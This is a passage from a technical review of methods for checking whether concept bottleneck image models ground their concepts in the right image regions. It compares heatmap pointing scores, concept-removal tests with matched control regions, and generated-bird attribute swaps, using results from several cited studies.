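Both numbers are easier to interpret alongside a baseline. The average part is present in about 9% of the training photographs, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right about 91% of the time. The models made fewer than half as many errors as that, which is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the 96% accuracy might lead a reader to expect. The average part covers 5.4% of the image, so a completely even heatmap would have an EPG of about 0.054. By this measure, the models' heatmaps were hardly more concentrated on the named part than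 an even one. EPG depends on the heatmap method, but it was also low with the two other methods the researchers tried.

The gap was smaller on PartImageNet, a larger collection with masks for 40 parts. Concept accuracy was 98% or 99%, and EPG ranged from 0.11 to 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for an even heatmap.

Alshami and colleagues also tested models trained on CUB with the SUB benchmark, which needs no heatmap and uses generated birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models recognised the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of the images. They correctly left out the old one in 50% to 61%, so they often still reported an attribute that was no longer there. Since most of these models were highly accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, the results fit a model that reports the usual attributes of the species it recognises, although generated birds may differ from photographs in other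 ways that confuse a network. The two figures have to be read together because a model that reported no attributes would score 100% on the second.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* provides the most direct evidence because it changes only how a single model learns. The researchers trained EA-CBM with three objectives that use region annotations, then trained it again with only the concept and class labels, keeping the architecture, images and concept labels the same. The table shows concept mean average precision and CTS, in per cent.

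| Images | Precision with region objectives | Precision without | CTS with region objectives | CTS without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 88.5 | 88.2 | 83.6 | 39.9 |
| Pascal-Part | 90.1 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 35.6 |
| MonuMAI | 81.5 | 79.0 | 91.3 | 49.2 |
| FunnyBirds | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 33.2 |
| CUB | 32.0 | 32.8 | 98.4 | 17.8 |
| CelebA | 73.2 | 73.4 | 99.9 | 64.8 |

Without the region objectives, CTS fell by 35 to 81 points, while precision changed by at most 2.5 points and rose slightly on CUB and CelebA. CTS on CUB fell to 17.8%, close to the 16% that a random peak would score. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drops in CTS are far larger than the variation between runs of the full model, which was below one point.

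As expected, CTS rises when a model trains on the regions that CTS checks, but precision hardly changed. On Pascal-Part, two versions of the model ranked the images for each concept equally well, yet one's heatmap peaked near the right part two and a half times as often as the other's. Concept scores on ordinary test images would not have distinguished the two versions.

### The right place but perhaps the wrong property

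The CUB results also show the opposite combination. With the region objectives, EA-CBM's heatmaps peaked near the right body part 98.4% of the time, but its mean average precision was only 32%. This version of CUB uses all 312 attributes and the workers' labels for each photograph. On average, an attribute that has a location is visibly present in about 9% of the test photographs, so a random ranking would score roughly 9%. The model therefore predicts these attributes much better than chance, but it is far worse at this than at finding the body part.

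The two scores can differ this much because many attributes share a location. Each crown colour, for example, is a separate attribute, but all of them are located at the same point on the bird. A model that found the crown and ignored its colour would score a hit for "blue crown" on every bird with a blue crown, and likewise for every other colour. It could pass a removal test for the same reason.

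The low precision doesn't prove that EA-CBM ignores colour, because the workers' labels contain mistakes that would lower even a perfect model's score. The best of the other twelve concept models reached only 31.6%. On FunnyBirds, where the software that draws the birds also supplies exact labels, EA-CBM scored above 99% for both precision and location. Poor labels may therefore explain much of the result on CUB, but CTS can't show whether the model distinguishes the colours, because it would be just as high for a model that confused them. Comparing the heatmaps for "blue crown" and "red crown" wouldn't show this either, since both should peak on the crown. A tester has to compare the model's scores on birds with crowns of different colours, using reliable labels.

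## Whether erasing a region measures reliance or damage

Blacking out a bird's bill in a photograph removes the bill but also adds a black patch. If the model then stops reporting a black bill, it may have relied on the bill, or the patch may have disturbed the model. Alshami and colleagues left masking tests out of their comparison of concept models because such edits can introduce artefacts, which are changes in the prediction caused by the edit itself. Raman and colleagues accept that a masked photograph differs from the training images, but they argue that the difference is not large because most of the picture remains. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* assumes that any removal may disturb the model and uses control regions to estimate by how much.

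### Where the worry comes from

This concern is older than concept removal. Researchers often compare heatmap methods by deleting the pixels that each heatmap ranks highest and checking how far the network's accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a stricter version called remove and retrain (ROAR), which deletes the top-ranked pixels from the whole dataset and trains a new network on the edited images. Because the new network was trained on images with holes, a drop in its accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels held useful information.

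ROAR can't settle the question for a concept model because, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, it measures a series of retrained networks and not the particular model under test. A concept model retrained on images with the birds' bills erased would learn to infer the bill's colour from the head, because the labels would still give that colour, regardless of what the original model did. Later work also found faults in ROAR as a test of heatmaps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

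In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs without retraining the classifier. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. The crossword label is understandable, because scattered black squares resemble a crossword. Across many photographs, the predictions drifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "carton", and they changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions had largely lost any connection to the picture.

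The same researchers also showed that this bias can ruin a removal test. They ranked image regions with LIME, which switches regions off in different combinations, and then counted how many predictions changed as they removed the top-ranked regions. For the ResNet, removing regions in random order changed predictions about as fast as following LIME's ranking, so the test mostly measured damage to the image rather than the importance of the regions.

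A vision transformer avoids most of the problem. It divides the image into small squares, called tokens, and can process any subset of them, so a tester can drop the tokens that cover a region without replacing them. In the same experiments, a transformer mostly kept its original predictions, and removing the regions it had ranked highest changed them faster than removing random ones. Convolutional networks need a complete image, but training them on images with half the squares removed reduced the bias. But if the labels stay the same, this training teaches a concept model to report a black bill when the bill is hidden, which is the fault the tester wants to detect.

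These experiments removed far more of the image than many concept tests do. The average beak in Pascal-Part would fill only about one and a half of those squares. But some concept masks are large. The discs that Raman and colleagues used on CUB could cover up to 28% of a square picture before trimming.

### Which way the errors push

Errors in a removal can raise or lower concept removal accuracy, depending on what the model uses. The test starts from images where the model predicts that the concept is present. If the model doesn't use the bill, its true score is 0%, and errors can only raise it by changing some of those predictions to "absent". If the model depends entirely on the bill, its true score is 100%, and errors can only lower it.

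A patch unlike anything in the training images usually raises the score, because it changes predictions that didn't depend on the covered part. A patch that resembles the concept is an exception. For example, black is a poor fill for testing "black bill" because the model may still detect a black bill in the patch itself.

The outline of a patch tends to lower the score. If the mask follows the bill exactly, it leaves a flat silhouette of the bill in the edited photograph, and a model that properly detects long or hooked bills may still detect one. This risk is much smaller for colour concepts.

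A mask that also covers neighbouring parts raises the score. Suppose the model infers a black bill from a black forehead. A wide disc over the bill hides the forehead too, so its prediction changes to "absent" and the model passes a test it should fail.

Traces of the concept left after erasure lower the score. A mask that is slightly too small leaves a rim of bill, and a blur leaves a dark smudge where a black bill was. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that even replacing pixels with their mean, or with any other fixed value, does not necessarily remove the information. Some colour may therefore have survived when Saralajew and colleagues blurred body parts. Any surviving colour can't have been enough to keep every model's scores up, because the same blurring lowered their patch-based model's scores a great deal.

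No single mask avoids all these errors. A wider mask removes the outline and the traces, but it hides more of the neighbouring parts and damages more of the picture. A tester therefore has to vary the mask or compare it with a control.

### Changing the fill and the size

Raman and colleagues found the same pattern on CUB with black masks and with average-colour masks, so the result did not depend on the patches being black. But both kinds of mask are uniform and have the same edges, so the comparison can't rule out a disturbance that any flat patch would cause.

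Varying the size of the mask is more informative. The largest masks in the tail experiment were wide enough to hide the tail completely. Hiding that much of the bird should also lower the model's confidence, but its confident predictions changed little, so damage is not a plausible explanation for this result.

Raman and colleagues' masking scores for their drawings of triangles and squares are a useful check on the method itself. They list these scores in a table, although they write in its caption that they left this test out. The shapes at different positions are independent, so only a shape's own position gives evidence about it. If squares and triangles are equally common, and a model relies only on that position and gives a fixed answer whenever the position is masked, then masking it should change the model's scores by 0.5 on average. Masking another position should not change them.

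| Model | Masking the shape's own position | Masking another position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |

The standard CBM behaved almost ideally, which shows that masking can detect reliance on a region when it exists. The other two models' outputs changed nearly as much under the wrong mask as under the right one. These models can't have been using the other shape as a proxy, because it carried no information about the first and all three models were perfectly accurate, so the change more likely came from damage done by the mask.

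This affects how to read the CUB results, where every model responded about equally to both kinds of mask. CEM and ProbCBM may have done so because they are sensitive to masks in general. Reliance on other body parts better explains the standard CBM's responses, though a bird photograph may be easier to damage than a simple drawing.

### Designing a control region

Erasing a control region should do the same damage as the real removal without hiding the concept, so the two should match in size, shape and fill. Scattered random pixels would be a poor control for a solid patch because, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains, removing random pixels can add a confusing pattern and change the predictions more than an orderly removal does.

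*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* copies the mask of the concept region and shifts it elsewhere on the same object. The copy must keep at least 95% of its area, lie at least 95% inside the object, and not overlap the original. Each concept region gets up to two of these shifted copies as controls. The researchers widen every mask by three pixels and soften its edge, which helps reduce leftover traces of the concept and visible outlines of the mask. They then fill the masked area with the average colour of the rest of the picture. On CUB, they use square masks around the annotated points, with sides from 12% of the bird's length for an eye to 32% for a wing.

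They then subtract the average control drop from the concept drop, keeping the sign of each change. Suppose the raw score for "black bill" is 3.0, and it falls to 1.2 without the bill and to 2.6 and 2.8 with the two controls. The drops are 1.8 for the bill and an average of 0.3 for the controls, so the extra drop is 1.5. If removing the bill had raised the score to 3.4, the extra drop would be −0.7.

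The researchers also use matched removals to train their model, but with different controls and a different fill from the test. Where possible, the training controls are other annotated parts of the object, chosen to match the concept region's area as closely as possible. The training fill is a mixture of blurred image content, the average colour of each column of pixels, and some noise. Because the test uses another fill, a model can't pass it merely by recognising the kind of patch it saw in training.

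Shifted masks match the concept region in size and shape, but not in how much the covered area matters. A copy of the bill's mask may land on plain feathers, which help little in identifying the species. In the blurring test by Saralajew and colleagues, hiding another named body part lowered the scores more than hiding a random area did, so controls on other parts, like the ones used in training here, would make a harder test. The rules also exclude some concepts, because a region that fills much of the object, as hair does in many portraits, may leave nowhere to put a copy. Out of samples of up to 3,000 image-concept pairs per dataset, between 469 and 2,788 had a valid control.

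### Drawing the image again

Computer-drawn images remove the need for a patch. Heidemann and colleagues could render a scene again without one shape, and the software filled in the background and shadows. Training scenes also normally lacked some shapes, so the edited image was similar to those the network was trained on.

FunnyBirds has a similar advantage, since its training images include birds with parts removed, and *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* labels the missing parts as absent. This may be one reason CEM responded much more selectively to removals on FunnyBirds than on photographs of real birds, which always have bills.

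*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible generator, which draws fictional robots with nine body parts, such as a head that is square or round and knees that are present or absent. There are 7,680 robots in 71 colour schemes, and the user decides how often each one appears. The researchers built it to study how well concept models support human decisions, but it would also suit removal tests. A tester could make two parts occur together in training, then draw the same robot with only one of them changed. However, results from drawn images such as these robots or cartoon birds may not hold for a model trained on photographs.

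### Asking an image generator to remove the concept

Hand editing is no longer the only alternative to masks, because image generators can now edit real photographs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-Image-1 to remove 41 concepts from about 2,100 photographs. They prompted it to remove the concept completely and otherwise keep the image as similar as possible. In one example, it removed the grass around a golf ball. The edits and part of the study's other image generation together took less than eight hours and cost about $150.

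The study tested ordinary image classifiers, not concept bottleneck models. To check the edits, the researchers measured how much removing each concept reduced its estimated importance to the class and the classifier's probability for that class. If the edits worked, larger drops in importance should have come with larger drops in probability. The rank correlation between the two drops was 0.656, which the researchers take as support for the removal method.

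This check is weaker than it may seem, because both quantities come from the same classifier, and an edit that spoiled the whole picture would also lower both. The correlation doesn't establish that the concept is gone or that everything else stayed the same. The second condition is almost impossible to meet for some requests. For example, the researchers also removed "sphere" from golf balls, which would change most of the ball. A better check would have people judge both conditions from the edited images.

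### Replacing one attribute with another

SUB, the set of generated birds that Alshami and colleagues used instead of masks, includes such a check. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) created it by replacing an attribute with another of the same type. For example, a blue jay gets a yellow crown in place of its blue one, so the bird still has a crown and the image has no hole.

Getting a generator to draw this bird is difficult because the generator has learned the same correlations as the concept models. When Bader and colleagues asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown, they got an ordinary blue jay. They instead generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, the generator predicts the noise to remove from each image, and the method averages the two predictions where they are similar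 and keeps them separate where they differ. The method gradually reduces the averaging so that the images finish independently, and the researchers discard the second one.

The researchers then kept only the 33 species that a bird classifier recognised in every one of 20 generated images. For each pairing of a species with a new attribute, they made 500 images, and a model that answers questions about pictures selected the 50 in which the attribute was clearest. Human annotators checked a sample for each attribute, and the researchers kept only attributes that were clearly present at least 90% of the time. They also dropped pairings in which too much else about the bird had changed. This left 38,400 images, covering 768 pairings and 32 new attributes.

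Alshami and colleagues report two scores:

S⁺ = share of images in which the model reports the new attribute

S⁻ = share of images in which the model does not report the old attribute

Guessing by coin flip would score 50% on both S⁺ and S⁻. A guesser that reports each attribute as present in a share q of the images, without looking at them, has an S⁺ of q and an S⁻ of 1 − q, so its two scores always add up to 100%. A model that recognised the species and reported that species' usual attributes would score 0% on both. The table shows these reference points with the results for six models trained on CUB, in per cent. AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another, the two versions of SCBM model the correlations between concepts, and MCBM is designed to keep unrelated information out of each score.

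| Model | New attribute reported (S⁺) | Old attribute left out (S⁻) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Always "absent" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Recites the species | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard CBM | 28.3 | 61.2 | 89.4 |
| CEM | 32.6 | 52.3 | 84.9 |
| AR-CBM | 33.9 | 50.2 | 84.0 |
| SCBM, amortised | 33.9 | 52.1 | 86.0 |
| SCBM, global | 30.7 | 51.1 | 81.9 |
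| MCBM | 32.9 | 58.9 | 91.8 |

Alshami and colleagues describe the S⁺ scores as below random chance. They are lower than a coin flip would get, but random guessing that rarely reported an attribute would also have a low S⁺, so the sums are better evidence. All six sums are below 100, so each model reported the old attribute, which was no longer visible, more often than the new one. The standard CBM, for example, reported the old attribute in 38.8% of the images and the new one in 28.3%. MCBM's result is the least certain because its S⁺ varied by 18 percentage points between training runs.

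Part of the difference could come from the choice of attributes. If the old attributes were mostly common colours and the new ones rare, even a model that guessed according to the frequencies in CUB would have scores that sum to less than 100. Concept removal accuracy counts only images in which the model first predicted the concept, but SUB images have no unedited originals on which to check this. An S⁻ of 61% therefore includes birds for which the model would never have predicted the old attribute, and it probably overstates how often the replacement changed the model's prediction.

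The generated images may confuse the models in other ways, but the filtering makes this a weaker objection than it is for black patches. The species classifier performed well on generated birds from these 33 species, and the chosen images show the new attribute especially clearly. However, selecting the most recognisable species makes it easier for a model to predict a species' usual attributes instead of detecting those in the image. Bader and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on labels for individual images, so species-level labels are not the only cause.

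### Which removal results survive

The results are most secure where the model's prediction hardly changed. Damage to the image and the covering of neighbouring parts both tend to change predictions, so they can't explain a prediction that stays the same. This applies to the tail experiment and to the photograph from which Heidemann and colleagues edited out the bill, which the model still described. A leftover outline or trace of the erased part could also keep the prediction the same, but a disc much larger than the tail would leave neither, and a careful edit by hand probably wouldn't either. SUB supports the same conclusion without erasing anything.

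A drop in concept score is much weaker evidence of reliance when there is no control. Jeon and colleagues' finding that most of each concept score remained after deletion still holds, but their ranking of the three models by the size of the drop does not.

Among the results that show a change, comparisons with a matched control are the best evidence of reliance. For CEM on CUB, removing the right region lowered the score more than the control did in about two-thirds of cases, and damage from the patch alone would have given about half. Raman and colleagues found almost no preference for the right region in CEM, but the two results may be compatible. The discs they used as masks could cover more than a quarter of the picture, while the square that hides a beak in the other test covers about 1.5% of a 224 × 224 image when the bird is 150 pixels long. Damage from a mask many times larger could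 easily hide a small preference for the right region.

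## Whether a heatmap shows the evidence a model used

When a heatmap for "black bill" peaks on the wing, either the model or the heatmap method may be at fault. A hit can also be misleading, because a method that tended to highlight birds' faces would score hits for "black bill" even if the model didn't use the bill.

Margeloiu and colleagues suspected this of their own heatmaps. Heidemann and colleagues justified their caution by citing a study that had found a fault in Guided Grad-CAM, the method they used.

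### Testing heatmaps on a scrambled network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) is based on the idea that a heatmap can't explain a model if it stays the same when the model changes. In one check, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

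Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

The results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, the main method in Margeloiu and colleagues' study, and for Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the score at that pixel. In one example, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the signs of the values changed, and the rank correlation with the original map, with signs included, fell to zero almost immediately. The outline comes from the image itself, since both methods multiply by pixel values. A "wing pattern" map that covers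 the whole bird is therefore weak evidence about the model. The "leg color" maps are better evidence, because plain gradients, which passed the checks, missed the leg too.

The failure of Guided Grad-CAM is less damaging to the pointing game than it sounds, because the peak must still lie where the Grad-CAM map is above zero. Guided backpropagation then determines the exact pixel. If a scene contains a few well-separated shapes, as many of Heidemann and colleagues' scenes do, Grad-CAM can determine which shape contains the peak, and the edges highlighted by guided backpropagation only determine where on that shape it falls. In a bird photograph, however, the bill, eye and forehead may share one or two Grad-CAM cells, so the edges may determine which part contains the peak.

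### Objections to the checks

Some of the failures may be due to the test images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks with two objects, only one of which determines the answer. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random but only the espresso when it was trained, so it passed this test.

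This result may not carry over to concept models. The network in the espresso task never had to recognise a baboon, so it could ignore baboons. A concept model has to detect bills, bellies and tails in the same photograph, and its "bill" map should leave out anything the network uses only to detect the other parts. Guided backpropagation is bad at leaving out such evidence, as the photograph of the cat and the dog showed.

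A method can also pass for bad reasons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the checks with a test that blurs the 30 patches a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than plain gradients, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse on the randomisation check. They give two main reasons for the conflict:

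- The check rewards noise. One common measure of similarity between heatmaps, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is close to zero for maps that are unrelated patch by patch, so a heatmap of pure noise would pass easily. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, the upper layers can't respond to it whatever their weights, so a correct heatmap should stay blank there. Strong signals also tend to remain influential. By one of the paper's theorems, if one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh the stronger one is only about 3%.

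Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should depend on the model's weights. They recommend using the randomisation check only to see whether the heatmap changes, not to rank the methods that pass. Their own blurring test is also imperfect, because its results depend on how the tester edits the image.

The test result can also depend on how similarity is measured. For the ImageNet network, Adebayo and colleagues found that Grad-CAM had SSIM values about as high as those of the two methods that failed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in heatmap. After the researchers randomised the network, the heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a failure. But the hottest tenth of its patches overlapped with the original hottest tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap matters more for the pointing game,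 which uses only the hottest part of the map.

Researchers still use the checks, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats randomisation as one diagnostic among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. A more direct check for concept models would be to repeat the pointing game after randomising the weights. If the maps hit the bill 70% of the time with the trained model and 65% with the random one, training explains little of the score.

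### One model, three different scores

Alshami and colleagues measured how much the choice of heatmap method matters. They computed EPG for six supervised models with three methods:

| Images | Heatmap method | Standard CBM | CEM | AR-CBM | SCBM, amortised | SCBM, global | MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Grad-CAM | 0.280 | 0.403 | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.344 | 0.260 |
| CUB | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.646 | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.525 |
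| CUB | Input×Gradient | 0.219 | 0.288 | 0.271 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.293 |
| PartImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.145 | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.141 | 0.174 |
| PartImageNet | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.221 | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.220 |
| PartImageNet | Input×Gradient | 0.114 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Pascal-Part | Grad-CAM | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| Pascal-Part | Guided Grad-CAM | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.099 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
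| Pascal-Part | Input×Gradient | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.059 |

The standard CBM on CUB scores 0.28, 0.65 or 0.22 depending on the heatmap method, with the same model, photographs and concept regions. The Guided Grad-CAM score of 0.65 suggests that most of the evidence is in the right place, while the Input×Gradient score of 0.22 suggests that less than a quarter of it is. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. Guided Grad-CAM produces finer maps than Grad-CAM, whose large cells spill over the borders of small parts, but much of the added detail comes from edges in the photograph.

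The order of the models changes too. On CUB, MCBM comes last with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but ties for first with Input×Gradient. AR-CBM is well ahead of the standard CBM with Grad-CAM and slightly behind it with Guided Grad-CAM. Alshami and colleagues report these rank correlations between the orderings:

| Images | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient |
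|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

With only six models, these correlations are imprecise. Two unrelated orderings would have a correlation of 0.54 or more about one time in seven, and a single model can change the result. Leaving out MCBM raises both of the −0.03 values on CUB to 0.70 but lowers the correlation between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM from 0.54 to 0.20. The high agreement between those two methods on Pascal-Part is also less informative than it looks, because every Guided Grad-CAM map is a Grad-CAM map multiplied by a second map.

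Alshami and colleagues conclude that the models' weak grounding is not just a result of using one particular heatmap method. This is convincing for Pascal-Part, where no model scored above 0.10 with any method, and fairly convincing for PartImageNet, where the highest score was 0.23. On CUB, whether most of the evidence appears to be in the right place depends on the method.

### What a correct peak can hide

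Even a heatmap that represents a network's last layer exactly can mislead, because each cell in that layer draws on much more of the photograph than the square it covers in the heatmap. The area that can influence a cell is its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) evaluates networks that classify images by matching their parts to learned examples, and reports that the smallest average receptive field among them is about 70% of the image. A cell over the bill can therefore contain information from the wings, such as that the bird is a crow. If that information produces the score for "black bill", the heatmap still peaks on the bill and the test counts a hit.

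Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested networks of this kind on CUB. For each photograph, they took the learned example with the strongest match and drew a box around the hottest tenth of its heatmap. An algorithm then changed only the pixels outside the box to weaken the match. If all the evidence were inside the box, this would have no effect. In one example, the strength of the match fell by 75%, and in another, the hot area moved elsewhere. The changes were adversarial, like the ones Raman and colleagues made to drawn shapes. They therefore show that distant pixels can influence a cell, but not how much they do in ordinary photographs.

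Coarse grids have the opposite effect: they can cause a map to fail the test even when the model used the right evidence. Suppose a Grad-CAM map has 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide, and the hottest cell is always the one that contains the centre of the beak. Enlarging the map puts the peak at the centre of that cell. An average beak in Pascal-Part is about 19 pixels wide, so the peak lands on it only if the beak's centre is within 9.5 pixels of the cell's centre, both horizontally and vertically. For a beak placed at random in the cell, the probability is (19/32)², or about 35%, so a perfect detector would fail the strict pointing game nearly two-thirds of the time. On a 16 × 16 grid, where each cell is 14 pixels wide, it would always pass with a beak of this size.

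The peak can also conceal a second source of evidence. Suppose a network's score for "black bill" is the larger of two numbers, b from the bill and h from the head:

s = max(b, h)

For a crow with b = 4.0 and h = 3.9, the score is 4.0. The gradient of s is 1 with respect to b and 0 with respect to h, because a slight change in h would not affect the score. A gradient-based heatmap would therefore put all the evidence on the bill, and both the pointing game and EPG would give a perfect result. But without the bill, the score would fall only to 3.9. EPG can reveal a second source that contributes to the score, but not one that the network would use only if the first were removed.

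### Heatmaps that are part of the model

Some concept models remove the doubt about the heatmap method by computing the concept score from a map. EA-CBM, the model from *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, gives each location p a score for concept c and then averages the scores over all N locations:

e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c

z_c = (1/N) Σ_p e_c(p)

Here F(p) is the list of features at location p, w_c is the list of weights for the concept, and b_c is a constant. The gradient of z_c with respect to F(p) is w_c/N at every location. Grad-CAM uses these gradients as its weights, so its map is max(0, w_c · F(p)), up to a constant factor. This is the positive part of each location's contribution to the score, leaving aside b_c.

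When a model's heatmaps are exact, a miss can't be caused by Grad-CAM's approximations. The version of EA-CBM trained without region annotations has exact maps, and its CTS on CUB was 17.8%, close to chance. The post-hoc CBMs that Aysel and colleagues tested also had exact maps, which located body parts only slightly better than guessing. Bad heatmap methods are therefore not the only cause of poor pointing scores.

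An exact map still shows only which cells produced the score, not which pixels influenced those cells. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* acknowledges this and reports an experiment in which two versions of EA-CBM were almost equally good at pointing but depended on the concept region's pixels to different degrees. One version was trained with an objective that rewards a larger drop in the score when the concept region is removed, and the other was trained without it. Their CTS differed by at most 1.1 points on any of the six collections. But the average drop after removing the region ranged from 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations across the collections with the objective, and from 0.10 to 0.84 without it. Control removals lowered the scores by at most 0.21 in both versions.

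The peak of an exact map may also account for little of the score. Suppose one cell on the bill contributes 10 units and 60 cells on the rest of the bird contribute 0.5 each. The peak is on the bill, but 30 of the 40 units come from elsewhere. EPG would be 25%, which for this kind of model is exactly the bill's share of the cells' positive contributions.

Evidence can be tied to particular pixels only if the model also limits which pixels can affect each cell. In the patch-based model from Saralajew and colleagues, nothing outside a patch can affect the evidence in it, so the model's low hit rates for tails and legs are hard to attribute to an inaccurate heatmap.

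### Comparing pointing scores fairly

Pointing scores are most informative when the tester changes one thing about a model and keeps the heatmap method fixed. The versions of EA-CBM with and without region annotations meet this condition because they use the same architecture and heatmap method. Comparisons between EA-CBM and other models are less controlled. For models that use only a summary of the whole image, the researchers had to compute Grad-CAM one step earlier in the network, where it is no longer exact. Some of EA-CBM's lead may come from heatmaps that suit it better, but that is unlikely to explain a 42-point lead on CUB.

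A method can favour one model even when it is applied to all of them, as MCBM's changes of rank suggest. A ranking is therefore more credible when several methods agree on it, especially if they work in different ways. The three methods Margeloiu and colleagues used all missed the leg, but all three rely on gradients, so they may share the same faults.

The ranking is also informative only if the scores are clearly better than chance. On Pascal-Part, the Input×Gradient scores range from 0.048 to 0.059, and a uniform heatmap would score about 0.054. MCBM's first place in that row is therefore not evidence that it locates parts well.

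Heidemann and colleagues' pointing result for the 3D shapes would benefit from such a baseline. They used one method on one network and concluded that it had learned the torus better than the icosphere. But the two shapes have different edges, which can affect a Guided Grad-CAM map regardless of what the network has learned. Playing the same game with a network trained on uncorrelated scenes would help separate these explanations. If the icosphere scores much higher there, its low score in the first network reflects what that network failed to learn, not just how the shape looks.

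## When the two tests disagree, and when models are trained to pass them

Suppose a model correctly reports a black bill in a photograph. After a tester removes the bill, the report either disappears (a flip) or stays. In the original photograph, the heatmap's peak is either on the bill (a hit) or somewhere else (a miss). This gives four possible outcomes:

| | The report disappears (flip) | The report stays (no flip) |
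|---|---|---|
| Peak on the bill (hit) | The model relies on the bill, though perhaps on its length instead of its colour. | The head or another part is enough for the report without the bill, or the heatmap cell over the bill contains information from elsewhere (a non-local feature). The edit may also have left a trace of the bill. |
| Peak elsewhere (miss) | The edit damaged the image or hid a neighbouring part that the model uses, or the heatmap is poor. The model may also need both the bill and the part under the peak. | The model uses a proxy, such as the head or the species. Less likely, the heatmap is poor and the edit left a trace. |

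Both tests can be correct when there is a hit without a flip, as with the network whose score was the larger of two numbers, one computed from the bill and one from the head.

A flip without a hit more often indicates a faulty measurement, but it can also be correct. The detector that reports an icosphere only when a torus is also present depends on both shapes, so removing the icosphere changes its report even if its heatmap peaks on the torus.

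Separate averages for the two tests don't show how often the tests disagree. If a model has hits in 70% of photographs and flips in 70%, these may be the same photographs, or as few as 40% may have both, with 30% having only a hit and 30% only a flip. A tester who runs both tests on the same true positives can count how many have both, only a hit, only a flip, or neither.

### Rankings that reverse

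Jeon and colleagues tested three models on four image collections, which gives 12 pairs of models to compare. Inclusion and the drop in score after deletion rank ten of these pairs the same way. The two exceptions are on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 types of car, and Fitzpatrick17k, the photographs of skin disease.

| Images | Model | Inclusion (%) | Overlap (%) | Drop after deletion |
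|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | Label-free CBM | 38.3 | 18.2 | 0.037 |
| Stanford Cars | VLG-CBM | 20.9 | 11.7 | 0.073 |
| Stanford Cars | Locality-aware model | 71.6 | 30.4 | 0.156 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Label-free CBM | 86.6 | 35.3 | 0.164 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | VLG-CBM | 64.8 | 22.1 | 0.104 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Locality-aware model | 84.6 | 36.9 | 0.273 |

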